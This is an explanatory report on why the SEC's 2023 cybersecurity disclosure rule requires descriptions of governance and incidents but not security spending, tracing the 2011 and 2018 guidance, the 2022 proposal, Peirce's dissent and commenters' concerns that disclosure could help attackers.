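# Why the 2023 SEC cybersecurity rule requires governance descriptions but not security budgets

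## What the rule requires and what it leaves out

In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule on how public companies report on cybersecurity. As a result, readers of a company's annual report can usually learn which board committee oversees cybersecurity, which executive runs the company's defences and what qualifies that person for the job, but usually not what the company spends on those defences. The SEC never proposed that companies disclose a spending figure, and SEC (2023), the adopting release, which explains the final rule, does not discuss one. Any explanation for the omission therefore has to draw on what the SEC wrote about related requirements, and part of it is inference.

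### How companies report to investors

US securities law works mainly through disclosure. The SEC makes companies publish information and leaves investors to judge whether a company is a good investment. Companies with this duty are called registrants, and they usually have it because their shares or bonds trade publicly. Most registrants file an annual report on Form 10-K. They also file a short report on Form 8-K when certain important events happen, such as a director's departure or a change of auditor.

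Two SEC regulations govern what companies put in their filings. The law firm Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) describes Regulation S-K as the primary regulation for non-financial reporting and Regulation S-X as the one that sets the form and content of financial statements. Regulation S-K consists of numbered items, each on one subject, such as legal proceedings, risk factors or executive pay. The 2023 rule added Item 106 to Regulation S-K, covering cybersecurity risk management and governance, and Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, covering cybersecurity incidents.

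Neither of the two regulations usually leads a company to disclose its total security spending. Financial statements normally include security staff salaries and software costs in broad expense lines, and no item in Regulation S-K requires a company to report the total separately. A security expense can appear in management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), the part of the annual report in which managers explain results, trends and costs, but only if it is large enough to matter to the company as a whole.

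### When a fact is material

The legal term for "big enough to matter" is "material," and the test for materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and placed five nominees on its ten-member board. TSC's shareholders then voted to sell the company to National. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the document sent out before the vote omitted several facts about National's influence, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

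The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The U.S. Supreme Court found that standard too low, reasoning that it would lead managers who feared lawsuits to bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The Court's test requires a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. This means the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information that investors have. Applying that test, the Court refused to rule that the facts Northway said were missing were material as a matter of law, in part because the document already showed National's stake and its five nominees.

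Twelve years later, in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, Justice Harry Blackmun applied the test to the buying and selling of securities. Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks. It then accepted an offer of $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Blackmun wrote that when an event may never happen, its materiality depends on weighing its probability against its size for the company.

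No reasonable investor would trade on the news that a thief stole one office laptop, with nothing sensitive on it, from a supermarket chain with $20 billion in annual sales. But many would trade if ransomware (software that locks a company's data until it pays) shut the chain's warehouses for the two weeks before Christmas, and that incident would be material even before anyone had added up the loss. A risk can also be material before it causes any harm. A one-in-twenty chance of a $2 billion loss probably deserves more of an investor's attention than a certain loss of $1 million.

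Blackmun rejected a fixed threshold for materiality, though managers would often prefer one, because a test that depends on any single fact will cover either too much or too little. He also addressed the argument that merger talks need secrecy. He wrote that secrecy bears on whether a company has a duty to disclose a fact, not on whether the fact is material. A fact about a company's defences can therefore be material to investors even if the SEC decides not to require its disclosure, since attackers can also read annual reports.

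The duty to disclose usually comes from a specific item. Rule 10b-5, the anti-fraud provision at issue in Blackmun's opinion, prohibits untrue statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make a company's statements misleading, but it does not require a company to publish every material fact it knows. Both the SEC and private investors can sue under it. Because no item covers spending, the supermarket chain can ordinarily stay silent about its security budget. But if it cuts that budget in half and then tells investors that it keeps raising its investment in security, failing to disclose the cut becomes a legal risk.

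### The rule in outline

Item 106 first requires a registrant to describe in its annual report the processes it has, if any, for assessing, identifying and managing material risks from cybersecurity threats. The points to address include whether these processes are part of the company's wider risk management, whether outside assessors, consultants or auditors take part, and whether the company has a way to oversee risks from its service providers. The company must also state whether cybersecurity threats, including past incidents, have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to. Because of the words "if any", the rule requires a description but does not require a company to have any particular process, or any process at all.

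The rest of Item 106 requires the registrant to describe how its board oversees cybersecurity risk, identify any committee that does this work, and explain how the board or committee learns about the risk. The registrant must also describe which management positions or committees handle the risk, what expertise the people in those roles have, how they keep track of incidents, and whether they report to the board. The SEC's original proposal would have required more detail, such as how often the board discusses cybersecurity risk.

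Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a registrant to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. That decision may come well after the company discovers the intrusion, but the company may not delay it unreasonably. The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company. A series of related attacks can count as one incident, and the rule applies whether the data was on the company's own machines or a cloud provider's. If the company does not yet know some of the required information, it must say so and amend the filing later. The US Attorney General can delay a filing by determining that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

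Foreign companies that report to the SEC must make comparable disclosures on Forms 20-F and 6-K. All of these disclosures must carry machine-readable tags, so an analyst can pull the same item from thousands of filings at once.

The rule took effect on 5 September 2023, but companies had to comply later. Item 106 applies to annual reports for fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2023, so companies that use the calendar year first made the disclosure in their reports for 2023, filed in early 2024. The incident reporting requirement began on 18 December 2023. Smaller reporting companies, an SEC category that includes most registrants with less than $250 million in publicly held stock, had until June 2024 to start reporting incidents but got no extra time for Item 106.

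### Process, resources and outcomes

Distinguishing three kinds of disclosure makes it easier to see what the rule leaves out. A process disclosure describes how an organisation manages a risk and who is responsible for it. For example, a supermarket chain might write that its head of security briefs the audit committee every quarter. A resource disclosure states how much money, staff or computing power the organisation devotes to the task. The chain might write that it spent $45 million on security last year and employs 130 security staff. An outcome disclosure describes what happened, for instance that attackers copied the payment details of two million customers in March and that the clean-up cost $30 million.

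Item 106 mostly requires companies to describe their processes, but it also requires them to disclose whether threats have already affected the business. That part of Item 106 and all of Item 1.05 cover outcomes. Neither item requires a company to state how much it devotes to security.

A few of the rule's requirements come close to budget disclosure. The SEC wanted companies to disclose their use of outside consultants and auditors so that investors would know how much of a company's security capacity is in-house and how much it buys from others. This gives investors only limited information about resources, because the rule does not require companies to name the firms, describe their services or disclose their fees. Companies must also describe the expertise of the managers responsible for cybersecurity, which is a kind of resource, but they do not have to give an amount.

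The 2022 proposal would have required companies to disclose whether and how they consider cybersecurity risks in business strategy, financial planning and capital allocation (deciding which parts of a business get funds). This was the proposal's closest approach to budget disclosure, but a company could have described that process in full without giving a dollar figure. The SEC left the element out of the final list. Some commenters wanted other metrics, such as a quantified estimate of each company's exposure to cyber risk. The SEC declined to require any such metric but left companies free to volunteer one.

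Governance descriptions, spending figures and incident reports are poor substitutes for one another. A board can receive quarterly briefings from a security team that has half the staff it needs. A company can spend heavily on tools that nobody configures properly, and a year without a reported incident may be due more to luck than to oversight or spending. Whether the rule requires a spending figure is therefore a separate question from whether investors would have learned much from one.

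### How a proposal becomes a rule

The SEC makes rules through a public procedure, and the procedure limits what the written record can reveal about a requirement that nobody proposed.

SEC staff draft a proposal, and the commissioners, five when every seat is full, vote on whether to publish it. The published proposal, called the proposing release, contains the draft text, the reasons for it and questions for the public. Anyone may respond, and companies, investors, trade associations, law firms and individuals send comment letters, which the SEC posts online. Staff then revise the draft, and the commissioners vote again. If a majority agrees, the SEC issues an adopting release with the final text, its answers to the main comments and an explanation of the changes.

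The SEC's proposal on executive pay, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), illustrates the early stages of rulemaking. The SEC issued it on 13 November 2026 and will accept comments until 60 days after it appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advises companies to keep preparing their 2027 filings under the existing requirements, which remain in force until the SEC adopts new ones.

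The cybersecurity rule took about sixteen months to go from proposal to final version. The SEC published the proposal on 9 March 2022 and accepted comments for 60 days, until 9 May. In October it reopened the comment period until 1 November because a fault in its online form may have affected some letters, according to a note in the official text of SEC (2023). The SEC received more than 150 letters, most of them mainly about incident reporting. The final version was narrower than the proposal in several places.

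Item 106 could change again by the same route. SEC chair Paul Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, invited the public to suggest amendments by 13 April 2026 that would focus the regulation on material information. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* lists, among other ideas, a simpler Item 106 with less description of cybersecurity policies and governance. The invitation to comment precedes any proposal and does not itself change the rule.

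The SEC's proposal did not include a security budget figure. In an adopting release, an agency explains how the final rule differs from the proposal and why it accepted or rejected commenters' requests, so it has little reason to explain why it left out something that was never in the draft. The SEC also had limited legal room to add a figure later, because courts expect a final rule to be a logical outgrowth of the proposal, so that the public has had a fair chance to comment on it. An agency that wants something substantially new generally has to propose again. The SEC might have argued that a spending figure followed from the proposal's element on capital allocation, but that would have been a stretch. By the time the comment letters came in, its realistic options were probably a rule without a budget figure or a second round of rulemaking.

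## From the 2011 guidance to the 2022 proposal

When the SEC proposed Item 106 in March 2022, companies already had some duty to discuss their security costs. SEC staff had explained this duty, which covers only material costs, in 2011, and the commissioners had restated it in 2018. Both relied on general disclosure rules that do not mention cybersecurity.

### The 2011 staff guidance

On 13 October 2011 the staff of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance published their view of what companies already had to disclose about cybersecurity. JD Supra (2011) describes the document as an apparent response, at least in part, to a letter from five US senators. The SEC's *CF Disclosure Guidance* (2011) had little formal weight, because it opens with a notice that it is not a rule and that the commissioners have neither approved nor disapproved it. But companies had good reason to follow it, since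 the same division reviewed their filings.

The staff listed higher protection costs among the possible consequences of an attack. These could include the costs of reorganising, hiring people, buying technology, training employees or bringing in outside experts. The guidance then went through the parts of an annual report where a company might discuss cybersecurity.

The 2011 staff guidance covered, among other sections, the risk factors section, where a company describes what could go wrong. The staff told companies to weigh how likely incidents were and how much they might cost, and to consider whether their preventive measures were adequate for their industry. A company might then need to describe its past incidents and their costs, the risky functions it outsourced and its insurance cover. The staff did not include spending on prevention in its list of suggested topics.

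The staff addressed spending in the passage on MD&A. They wrote that a company should discuss cybersecurity there if the costs of known incidents, or the risk of future ones, were reasonably likely to have a material effect on its results, cash position or financial condition. In their example, a company that loses valuable intellectual property in an attack and expects higher protection costs as a result should discuss the amount and duration of those costs, if material. The staff added that if the attackers take no intellectual property but the company materially increases its protection spending anyway, it should note the increase.

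To address the worry that disclosure would help attackers, the staff also wrote that securities law does not require details that would give intruders a "roadmap" into a company's network. Companies still had to avoid boilerplate and tell investors enough to understand their particular risks. The staff did not discuss whether a spending figure could serve as a roadmap, but they probably did not think it normally would, since they told companies in the same guidance to report material increases in protection spending.

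### The 2018 Commission guidance

In an interpretive release dated 21 February 2018, the commissioners themselves reinforced the staff's approach and added material on company policies and on insider trading before a breach becomes public (SEC, 2018). Mazor and Herrygers (2018), in *In the Spirit of Full Cybersecurity Disclosure*, noted that the release created no new disclosure obligations. According to Hunton's *SEC Publishes New Guidance on Public Company Cybersecurity Disclosures*, Commissioner Kara Stein was disappointed that it did not go further.

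But the release went a little further on costs than the staff had. The 2011 examples of higher protection spending all began with an attack. The commissioners wrote that the costs of *ongoing* cybersecurity efforts could also inform a company's MD&A, so a company that had never suffered a breach might still have to discuss its spending. They also said companies should consider the cost of maintaining protections, such as insurance and payments to service providers, when writing their risk factors. They repeated that companies need not publish a roadmap for attackers.

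None of this amounted to a general duty to publish a security budget, because the commissioners were only explaining how existing rules applied.

The SEC wrote in its 2022 proposing release that the 2011 and 2018 guidance would remain in place alongside Item 106 if it adopted the new rule. Even without that guidance, companies would still have to discuss material costs in MD&A under Item 303 of Regulation S-K. When the commissioners voted on the final text, Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on the Final Rule*, recalled the SEC's 2018 guidance that existing requirements for risk factors and MD&A could already compel a company to disclose material cybersecurity risks and incidents.

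### When a rise in spending becomes material

A hypothetical parcel company with $8 billion in revenue and $800 million in annual profit raises its yearly security spending from $50 million to $60 million. That is a 20% increase for the security department, but the extra $10 million is about 0.1% of the company's revenue and 1.25% of its profit. Fuel prices and wages would affect the company's results much more, and management could probably leave the increase out of MD&A.

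Then attackers copy millions of customer records, and the company launches a $150 million programme to rebuild its systems. If it spends the money within a year and records all of it as an expense, the cost will equal almost 19% of a normal year's profit. The company would probably have to explain this in its MD&A, because investors would need to know why profit fell and whether the cost will recur.

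Spread over three years, the programme would cost $50 million a year, or about 6% of annual profit. The case for requiring the company to discuss it would be weaker, but the company would probably still have to, because management has committed to the spending and knows it will reduce profit for three years. Companies can treat some spending on software for their own use as an asset and charge it against profit over several years. The cash would then leave the company well before the full cost reduced profit, so management might need to discuss the programme mainly for its effect on cash.

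Accountants often use 5% of profit as a first filter for materiality. The $10 million increase is below that threshold, and the programme is above it. But *Basic* ruled out a fixed threshold, and the SEC wrote in 2022 that judging the materiality of incidents is "not a mechanical exercise". The $10 million increase could be material if the company's profit were only $5 million above the minimum its lenders required, or if management knew the increase was the first step in a much larger rise.

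Investors can learn more from MD&A about large changes in spending than about the level of spending. Management would have to explain the new cost of the $150 million programme, but not necessarily mention the $60 million the company was already spending. Even a thorough discussion of the programme would therefore leave investors without the company's security budget.

It is also a poor way to find companies that spend too little. Suppose the parcel company had instead cut its budget from $50 million to $30 million. The saving would equal 2.5% of profit, and management might well not disclose it, unless the cut made a serious breach likely enough to be a material risk in itself. An investor worried about breaches would probably rather hear about that cut than about the $10 million increase.

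### Why the SEC thought guidance was not enough

Guidance had at least led companies to mention cybersecurity. In 2018, the SEC cited figures showing that over 88% of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, disclosed it as a risk in 2015. The complaint in 2022 was mostly about where companies put the information and how much they gave.

For the proposing release, SEC staff searched 7,683 annual reports and amendments that companies filed in 2020. About 64% of the 6,634 companies had disclosed something about cybersecurity. The ones that had not were much smaller, with average assets of $893 million against $14.1 billion for the rest. The staff then recorded where in the report the disclosures appeared:

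| Part of the annual report | Share of reports with any cybersecurity disclosure |
| --- | --- |
| Risk factors | 94.3% |
| Description of business | 20.5% |
| MD&A | 10.0% |
| Directors, executive officers and governance | 3.4% |
| Financial statements | 2.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some companies discussed the subject in several places. By these figures, only about 6% of all the companies mentioned cybersecurity in MD&A, and some of those mentions may have had nothing to do with costs. Security spending was probably too small to be material for most companies, so the low figure does not prove that they were ignoring the guidance.

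The evidence is better for the SEC's main point, that disclosure was scattered and uneven. Companies sometimes discussed cybersecurity alongside unrelated risks, which made the disclosure hard to find. Most companies that disclosed an incident in 2021 did not describe their cybersecurity oversight or policies, and some wrote only that cybersecurity was among the risks their board oversaw. After an incident, some companies estimated the cost and others gave far less detail. SEC staff also found press reports of incidents that the companies had never mentioned in their filings, although staff could not tell how many material incidents had gone unreported. In 2020, companies that disclosed a breach took an average of 53 days to do so after discovering it.

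The SEC's chair, Gensler (2022), argued that both companies and investors would benefit from disclosure that was "consistent, comparable, and decision-useful". To make disclosures comparable, the SEC proposed that every company discuss the same topics in the same place, but it did not propose a common measure for companies to report.

In the release, the SEC noted that a company's share price may be positively correlated with its investment in certain security technology. It concluded that investors would find it useful to know "whether and how" a company manages cybersecurity risk, and it proposed disclosures about that. It did not propose that companies disclose how much they invest, though the correlation might have supported such a requirement.

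### What the March 2022 proposal contained

Proposed Item 106(b) would have required a company to describe its policies and procedures, if it had any, for identifying and managing cybersecurity risks. The description would have had to cover eight elements where they applied. The right-hand column below shows whether each element is a process or an outcome disclosure.

| Element | What the company would have had to discuss | Kind |
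| --- | --- | --- |
| (b)(1) | Whether it has a programme for assessing cybersecurity risk, with a description | Process |
| (b)(2) | Whether it engages assessors, consultants, auditors or other outsiders for that programme | Process |
| (b)(3) | Whether it has policies for overseeing risks from service providers, including how security affects its choice of provider | Process |
| (b)(4) | What it does to prevent, detect and limit the effects of incidents | Process |
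| (b)(5) | Whether it has continuity and recovery plans | Process |
| (b)(6) | Whether past incidents led it to change its governance, policies or technology | Process |
| (b)(7) | Whether risks and past incidents have affected, or are reasonably likely to affect, its strategy, business model, results or financial condition, and how | Outcome |
| (b)(8) | Whether it considers cybersecurity risks in business strategy, financial planning and capital allocation, and how | Process |

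Proposed Item 106(c) covered governance. Its board provisions would have required a company to say whether the whole board, particular directors or a committee oversaw cybersecurity risk. The company would also have had to describe how the board learned about the risk, how often the board discussed it, and whether and how the board considered it as part of "business strategy, risk management, and financial oversight".

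The proposal would have required a company to describe which management positions or committees handled cybersecurity risk and what expertise their members had. The company would also have disclosed whether it had a chief information security officer, the executive who usually runs a company's defences, and to whom that person reported. It would have explained how the responsible managers kept track of incidents and how often they reported to the board. Proposed Item 407(j) separately covered directors' own cybersecurity expertise.

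The proposed Item 1.05 already had the four-business-day deadline for reporting incidents. Companies would have had to say when they discovered the incident and whether it was continuing, and briefly describe its nature and scope. They would also have had to disclose whether anyone had stolen, altered, accessed or misused data, how the incident affected operations, and whether they had fixed the problem or were still working on it. The SEC said it did not expect companies to publish technical details that would hamper their response.

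Proposed Item 106(d) would have required companies to use their quarterly and annual reports to update earlier incident disclosures, including any material effect on their finances and any resulting change in policy. Companies would also have had to disclose a series of small incidents that had become material when taken together, such as repeated attacks by the same group.

The incident items did not require companies to put a dollar figure on the damage. The SEC warned in its economic analysis that, without one, descriptions of an incident's impact might be too imprecise for investors to value the company properly, so investors might overreact or underreact.

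### Financial planning and financial oversight

Two of the proposed elements mentioned money directly. One covered financial planning and capital allocation, and the other covered the board's financial oversight. Neither would have required a company to disclose an amount.

Item 106(b)(8) concerned whether a company considers cybersecurity risks "as part of" its strategy, financial planning and capital allocation, "and if so, how". A company could have answered yes or no and, if yes, described its method. The parcel company might have written that its security chief submits funding requests each autumn and the finance committee ranks them against requests for new vans and warehouses by the losses each would prevent. That would be a fairly full answer, but it would not show whether the security budget was $5 million or $500 million.

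The SEC explained this element in terms of business strategy. A company that depends on collecting sensitive customer data, it said, might raise more capital to invest in better protection, infrastructure or training, while another might respond to the same risk by collecting less data. The SEC reasoned that either choice affects a company's financial planning and future performance, and that disclosure would help investors judge whether the company was becoming more resilient or more vulnerable.

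A spending figure would have been an imperfect answer to the SEC's question. The second company in that example might reduce its risk by collecting less data, without spending more on security, and its budget would not show the improvement. But if the first company had raised $300 million partly to rebuild its defences, it could hardly have explained how cybersecurity affected its capital allocation without mentioning the fundraising. The element might therefore have led some companies to disclose an amount, but only where the amount was needed to explain their capital allocation.

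Item 106(c)(1)(iii) was further from requiring companies to disclose a budget. It concerned how directors approach cybersecurity when they oversee the company's finances, and the SEC did not define "financial oversight". The SEC said the board items were meant to tell investors what role the board plays in managing cybersecurity risk. Cooley PubCo's *SEC proposes new cybersecurity rules* (2022) likewise presented "financial oversight" as part of the disclosure on board oversight. A company could have met the requirement by writing that the audit committee reviews the security budget every year, without disclosing the budget.

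A footnote to the proposing release makes it fairly clear that the proposal would not have required companies to disclose their security budgets. In explaining how companies would tag their disclosures for computers to read, the SEC wrote that the proposed requirements "do not expressly require the disclosure of any quantitative values". A company that chose to include a number would have had to tag it separately.

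### What the SEC asked the public

The proposing release contained 51 numbered questions for commenters. None of them raised the possibility of disclosing security spending, staffing or other resources.

Some of the questions did concern money. In question 5, the SEC asked whether companies should report an incident only if its expected cost passed a fixed threshold, such as a percentage of revenue or net income. Question 42 was about which metrics would help investors understand an incident's impact. Question 44 was about what it would cost companies to comply with the rule, including the cost of disclosure and of changes they might make in response, such as hiring experts.

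The SEC came closest to addressing resources in question 20, where it asked whether a company should specify if its security assessors and auditors were employees or outsiders. Readers could have learned from that disclosure who did some of the security work, but not how much work was done.

Commenters who wanted companies to disclose a budget figure could still ask for it. In question 17, the SEC invited them to name other aspects of a company's policies or governance that the company should disclose, and in question 50 it invited alternative approaches of any kind. But the SEC gave them no draft text for a budget requirement and no estimate of its costs and benefits. Its discussion of alternatives covered disclosure on company websites, slower reporting of incidents, an exemption for smaller companies and narrower tagging requirements.

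The release does not explain why its questions left out spending. Perhaps the SEC considered a budget figure and rejected it before publication, or perhaps nobody suggested one.

### The vote and Peirce's dissent

The commissioners voted 3–1 to publish the proposal. Gensler, Allison Herren Lee and Caroline Crenshaw voted in favour, Hester Peirce voted against, and the fifth seat was vacant.

Peirce objected that the proposed disclosures read like a list of expectations for how companies should run their security programmes. NAPA's *SEC Proposes Mandatory Reporting About Cybersecurity Incidents* quotes her warning that the proposal came close to making the SEC "the nation's cybersecurity command center", a role Congress had not given it. According to the meeting summary in SIFMA's *SEC Open Meeting*, she argued that the SEC regulates what public companies disclose, not what they do, and that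 it has less authority over them than over investment advisers and broker-dealers. JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Cybersecurity Disclosure* reports that she also objected that the 2018 guidance had made the rule unnecessary.

A disclosure rule can change companies' behaviour without ordering them to do anything differently. If every competitor describes a recovery plan in its annual report, a company without one has a reason to write one, even if that isn't the best use of its security team's time. Peirce later said in *Remarks at Meeting of the SEC Investor Advisory Committee* that she dissented because such a prescriptive proposal could shape companies' security programmes rather than merely elicit disclosure.

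The SEC answered that the proposal would require only disclosure, not changes to boards or risk management. But its economic analysis gives Peirce's argument some support. The SEC thought companies might respond by putting more resources into cybersecurity, and it counted the resulting fall in attacks as an indirect benefit. It also thought competition for investors could push companies that had invested little in security to invest more. The SEC thus hoped the rule would raise security spending at some companies, but the proposal would not have given investors a figure showing whether spending had risen.

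We can only infer how far Peirce's objection would have applied to a budget figure. Publishing budgets would probably have pressured companies to match their competitors' spending, which she might have seen as another way of steering their programmes. But a single total would have prescribed less about how a company organises its defences than the questions about recovery plans and reporting lines did. The majority never had to defend such a requirement, because it left spending under the existing rules on material costs, which Peirce already considered sufficient.

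## What commenters said about revealing security details and resources

Most of the critics who wrote to the SEC about proposed Item 106(b) were more worried about attackers than about the rule steering companies' security programmes, which was Peirce's main worry in 2022. The adopting release lists 27 letters in which commenters warned that the disclosures could leave companies more vulnerable to attack, and nine in which they warned that companies would model their security on the rule. The SEC's summary of the comments on Item 106(b) doesn't mention anyone asking for a spending figure or objecting to one.

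### Who wrote

The SEC's public file on the proposal contains letters from trade associations, investors, academics and people who work in security, including an accounting professor and a lead security analyst. It also records five meetings or video calls between 20 and 27 April 2022 in which SEC officials spoke with business groups and security companies that also sent letters.

According to Protiviti's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Enhancements*, seven senators sponsoring a bill on cybersecurity disclosure urged the SEC to issue the rule as proposed. Senator Rob Portman, however, was among the 27 objectors.

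The SEC cites 14 letters in support of Item 106(b), from commenters including CalPERS, which manages pensions for California's public employees; NASAA, the association of state securities regulators; Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network; the accounting firm PwC; and several security companies. Objectors included trade associations for banks, insurers, hospitals, restaurants, retailers and telecoms companies, along with individual companies such as the pipeline operator Enbridge.

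The dispute was only partly between investors and companies. Federated Hermes, an investment manager, was among the objectors, and the main association of company directors supported most of the proposal. The number of letters is also a poor measure of each side's support, since one letter could represent thousands of companies and another only one person.

Supporters mostly shared the SEC's complaint about existing disclosures. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called them "scattered and unpredictable". PRI wrote that investors could not tell from the disclosures whether companies had adequate governance and defences. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee wanted to extend Item 106 to companies about to go public, because they may face greater cybersecurity risks.

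### How disclosure might guide attackers

Suppose a ransomware group wants to attack a delivery company and has time for only one or two attempts. Under the proposal, every publicly traded delivery company would cover the same parts of its security programme in its annual report, with tags that let a computer collect the answers. The group could search for companies that described no recovery plan, since they might have to pay to get their data back. It could then read how one of those companies detects and responds to intrusions, and plan around it. The attack would lose money for shareholders, whom the SEC had designed the disclosure to help.

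Disclosure could therefore help attackers choose a target and carry out the attack. In her statement on the final rule, Peirce (2023) warned that the strategy and governance disclosures could do both.

According to the SEC, the objectors were particularly concerned about disclosing whether a company has cybersecurity policies, how it responds to incidents, what it changed after past incidents, and how it deals with outside service providers. Some supporters shared part of this concern. Tenable, a security company that backed Item 106(b) overall, wanted the SEC to drop the element on past incidents, saying this disclosure would undermine companies' security.

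The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), the largest US business lobby, tried to show what attackers might learn. It compared the proposal with the Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework divides security work into five functions. One basic activity under the "identify" function is to work out which processes and assets the business cannot do without. The Chamber argued that nothing in the draft prevented the SEC from forcing companies to publish such information. It added that if the SEC did not want that much detail, the agency should explain what it wanted beyond its 2018 guidance.

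The draft was vague, so the question was fair, but the example depends on reading the draft very broadly. A company can write that it keeps an inventory of its critical systems without publishing the inventory.

The concern about suppliers is more convincing. An attacker who breaks into one payroll provider may be able to reach all of its customers, so filings that showed which companies shared a provider would be valuable to attackers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that patterns in these disclosures could lead to widespread breaches. It wanted companies to confirm only that they apply their security policies when they choose and oversee suppliers. Blue Lava, a security company, by contrast asked the SEC to make companies name their outside security providers, so that investors could see over time whether breaches were more common among the customers of particular providers.

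Commenters also disagreed about whether companies with no cybersecurity policies should have to say so. NASAA wanted them to disclose this and explain why. The Investor Advisory Committee also favoured disclosure, because it thought most investors would consider a complete absence of cybersecurity governance "overwhelmingly material". The Energy Infrastructure Council was opposed, because attackers may target companies whose programmes they think are unsophisticated. The Institute of Internal Auditors doubted that any registrant lacked policies entirely.

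Two of the 27 objectors, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, still supported requiring companies without policies to say so. This is odd, because probably nothing else in an annual report would interest an attacker more. Perhaps they were worried about revealing operational detail, not about giving a yes-or-no answer.

### The comparison with the power grid

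Attackers can already learn a lot about a company without reading its annual report, for example by scanning its internet-facing systems for known flaws or buying stolen passwords. A general description in a filing might therefore add little to what they know.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce answered this point with an example from the electricity industry. In 2019, staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversee US grid reliability, proposed to publish the names of companies that had violated grid security standards, with limited other information. Some commenters argued that attackers probably knew much of the rest already. In 2020 the staff abandoned the plan and decided to stop publishing even redacted versions of the violation filings. They reasoned that publication could gather scattered facts in one place for attackers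 to combine and analyse.

The same reasoning applies to Item 106, which was meant to put scattered information in one place. But the grid filings dealt with specific failures to meet security standards, while Item 106 covers a company's general approach. The grid staff also defended secrecy by saying that the public has no legal role in enforcing grid standards. Securities disclosure exists for the public, so the SEC could not have dismissed the value of public disclosure so easily.

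### Whether investors and attackers need the same facts

The Internet Security Alliance (2022), a coalition of private-sector organisations, argued more generally that a description of security policies detailed enough for investors to judge a company's security would almost by definition be useful to attackers. It thought investors were unlikely to learn much from a description too vague to help expert attackers. The alliance doubted that the SEC could find a level of detail that would inform investors without helping attackers, or maintain it as threats changed.

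Investors and attackers often need different facts, although the argument against disclosing security details assumes they need the same ones. An investor may learn something from the fact that nobody briefs the board on security, but an attacker has more use for knowing about an unpatched server. Some facts are useful to both, such as the lack of a recovery plan, which makes a company a riskier investment and a better target. No wording of the rule could limit that information to investors.

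The alliance also weakened its own argument later in the letter by proposing that companies disclose what cyber incidents cost them, which it thought would inform investors without helping attackers.

### What the studies found

If filings guide attackers, companies that disclose more about their security should suffer more attacks, other things being equal. Citing two studies, the SEC wrote that academic research had not provided evidence that more detailed disclosures necessarily lead to more attacks.

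Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, compared the cybersecurity risk factors in companies' annual reports with the incidents those companies later reported. The SEC cited their finding that the specificity of the disclosures, measured by features such as how unusual a company's wording was, had no statistically significant relation to later incidents. The researchers wrote that they found no evidence that disclosure gives hackers a roadmap.

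Less reassuringly, Li and colleagues also found that the length of a company's cybersecurity risk factors was related to later incidents. Before the 2011 staff guidance, the mere presence of such a risk factor was too. Attackers who read annual reports could produce this pattern, but a simpler explanation is that companies knew when they were at risk and wrote about it. The results after 2011 fit that explanation, because presence was no longer significantly related to later incidents. The researchers suggest that the guidance may have encouraged companies to disclose cybersecurity risks whatever their actual level of risk.

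In the other study, published in 2013, Tawei Wang, Karthik Kannan and Jackie Rees Ulmer examined whether the wording of security risk factors was related to later breach announcements. According to the SEC's summary, risk factors that used terms about processes were less likely to be related to such announcements than those in more general language. This seems encouraging for Item 106, which is mostly about processes.

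A company with good security processes has more to describe and probably suffers fewer breaches anyway, which could hide any harm from disclosure. If good processes prevented ten breaches across a group of companies and describing those processes caused two, the group would still have eight fewer breaches. To detect the harm, researchers would need to compare companies with equally good defences but different disclosures.

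The SEC warned that the findings might not apply to the new rule. Both studies covered disclosures made voluntarily or under the 2011 guidance, when companies with weak processes could omit the subject. The new rule requires more detail about processes than earlier rules explicitly did, and its uniform format could make weaker companies easier to identify.

Researchers also can't count breaches that never become public. A company that is open about its security may be more open about its breaches, which would make disclosure look more dangerous than it is. Companies also tend to write more about cybersecurity after a severe breach, so the breach can cause the disclosure.

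Much of the later research studies investors' reactions or what makes companies disclose more, not how attackers choose targets. Item 106 has made a better test possible because nearly all registrants have had to cover the same topics since early 2024. Researchers could match companies on outside measures of security, such as scans for unpatched systems, and see whether those that describe weaker processes suffer more attacks. Evidence that criminal groups read annual reports would also help.

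In its 2022 letter, the Internet Security Alliance called the research inconclusive, and that still seems right. The two studies are some evidence against the idea that detailed risk factors cause many attacks. They are much weaker evidence about a mandatory rule, and they did not test spending figures.

### Changing security to suit the form

Nine letters warned that companies might model their security on the rule. All the organisations that sent them also raised the security objection, except the New York Stock Exchange and the Society for Corporate Governance.

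Suppose the security chief of the parcel company from the earlier example has $2 million left in her budget and wants to replace old warehouse scanners that attackers could use to get into the network. The company's lawyers point out that the annual report must say whether it uses outside assessors, and that most competitors use them. The company hires an assessor and keeps the scanners for another year. The annual report looks better, but the network is no safer unless the assessor finds a more serious weakness than the scanners.

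Like Peirce, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accused the SEC of micromanaging companies' boards and executives. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD, 2022) supported most of the proposal, but observed that whatever the SEC puts into Regulation S-K often becomes the operating standard for boards. The two groups therefore partly agreed on what the rule would do, but disagreed on whether that was a reason to oppose it.

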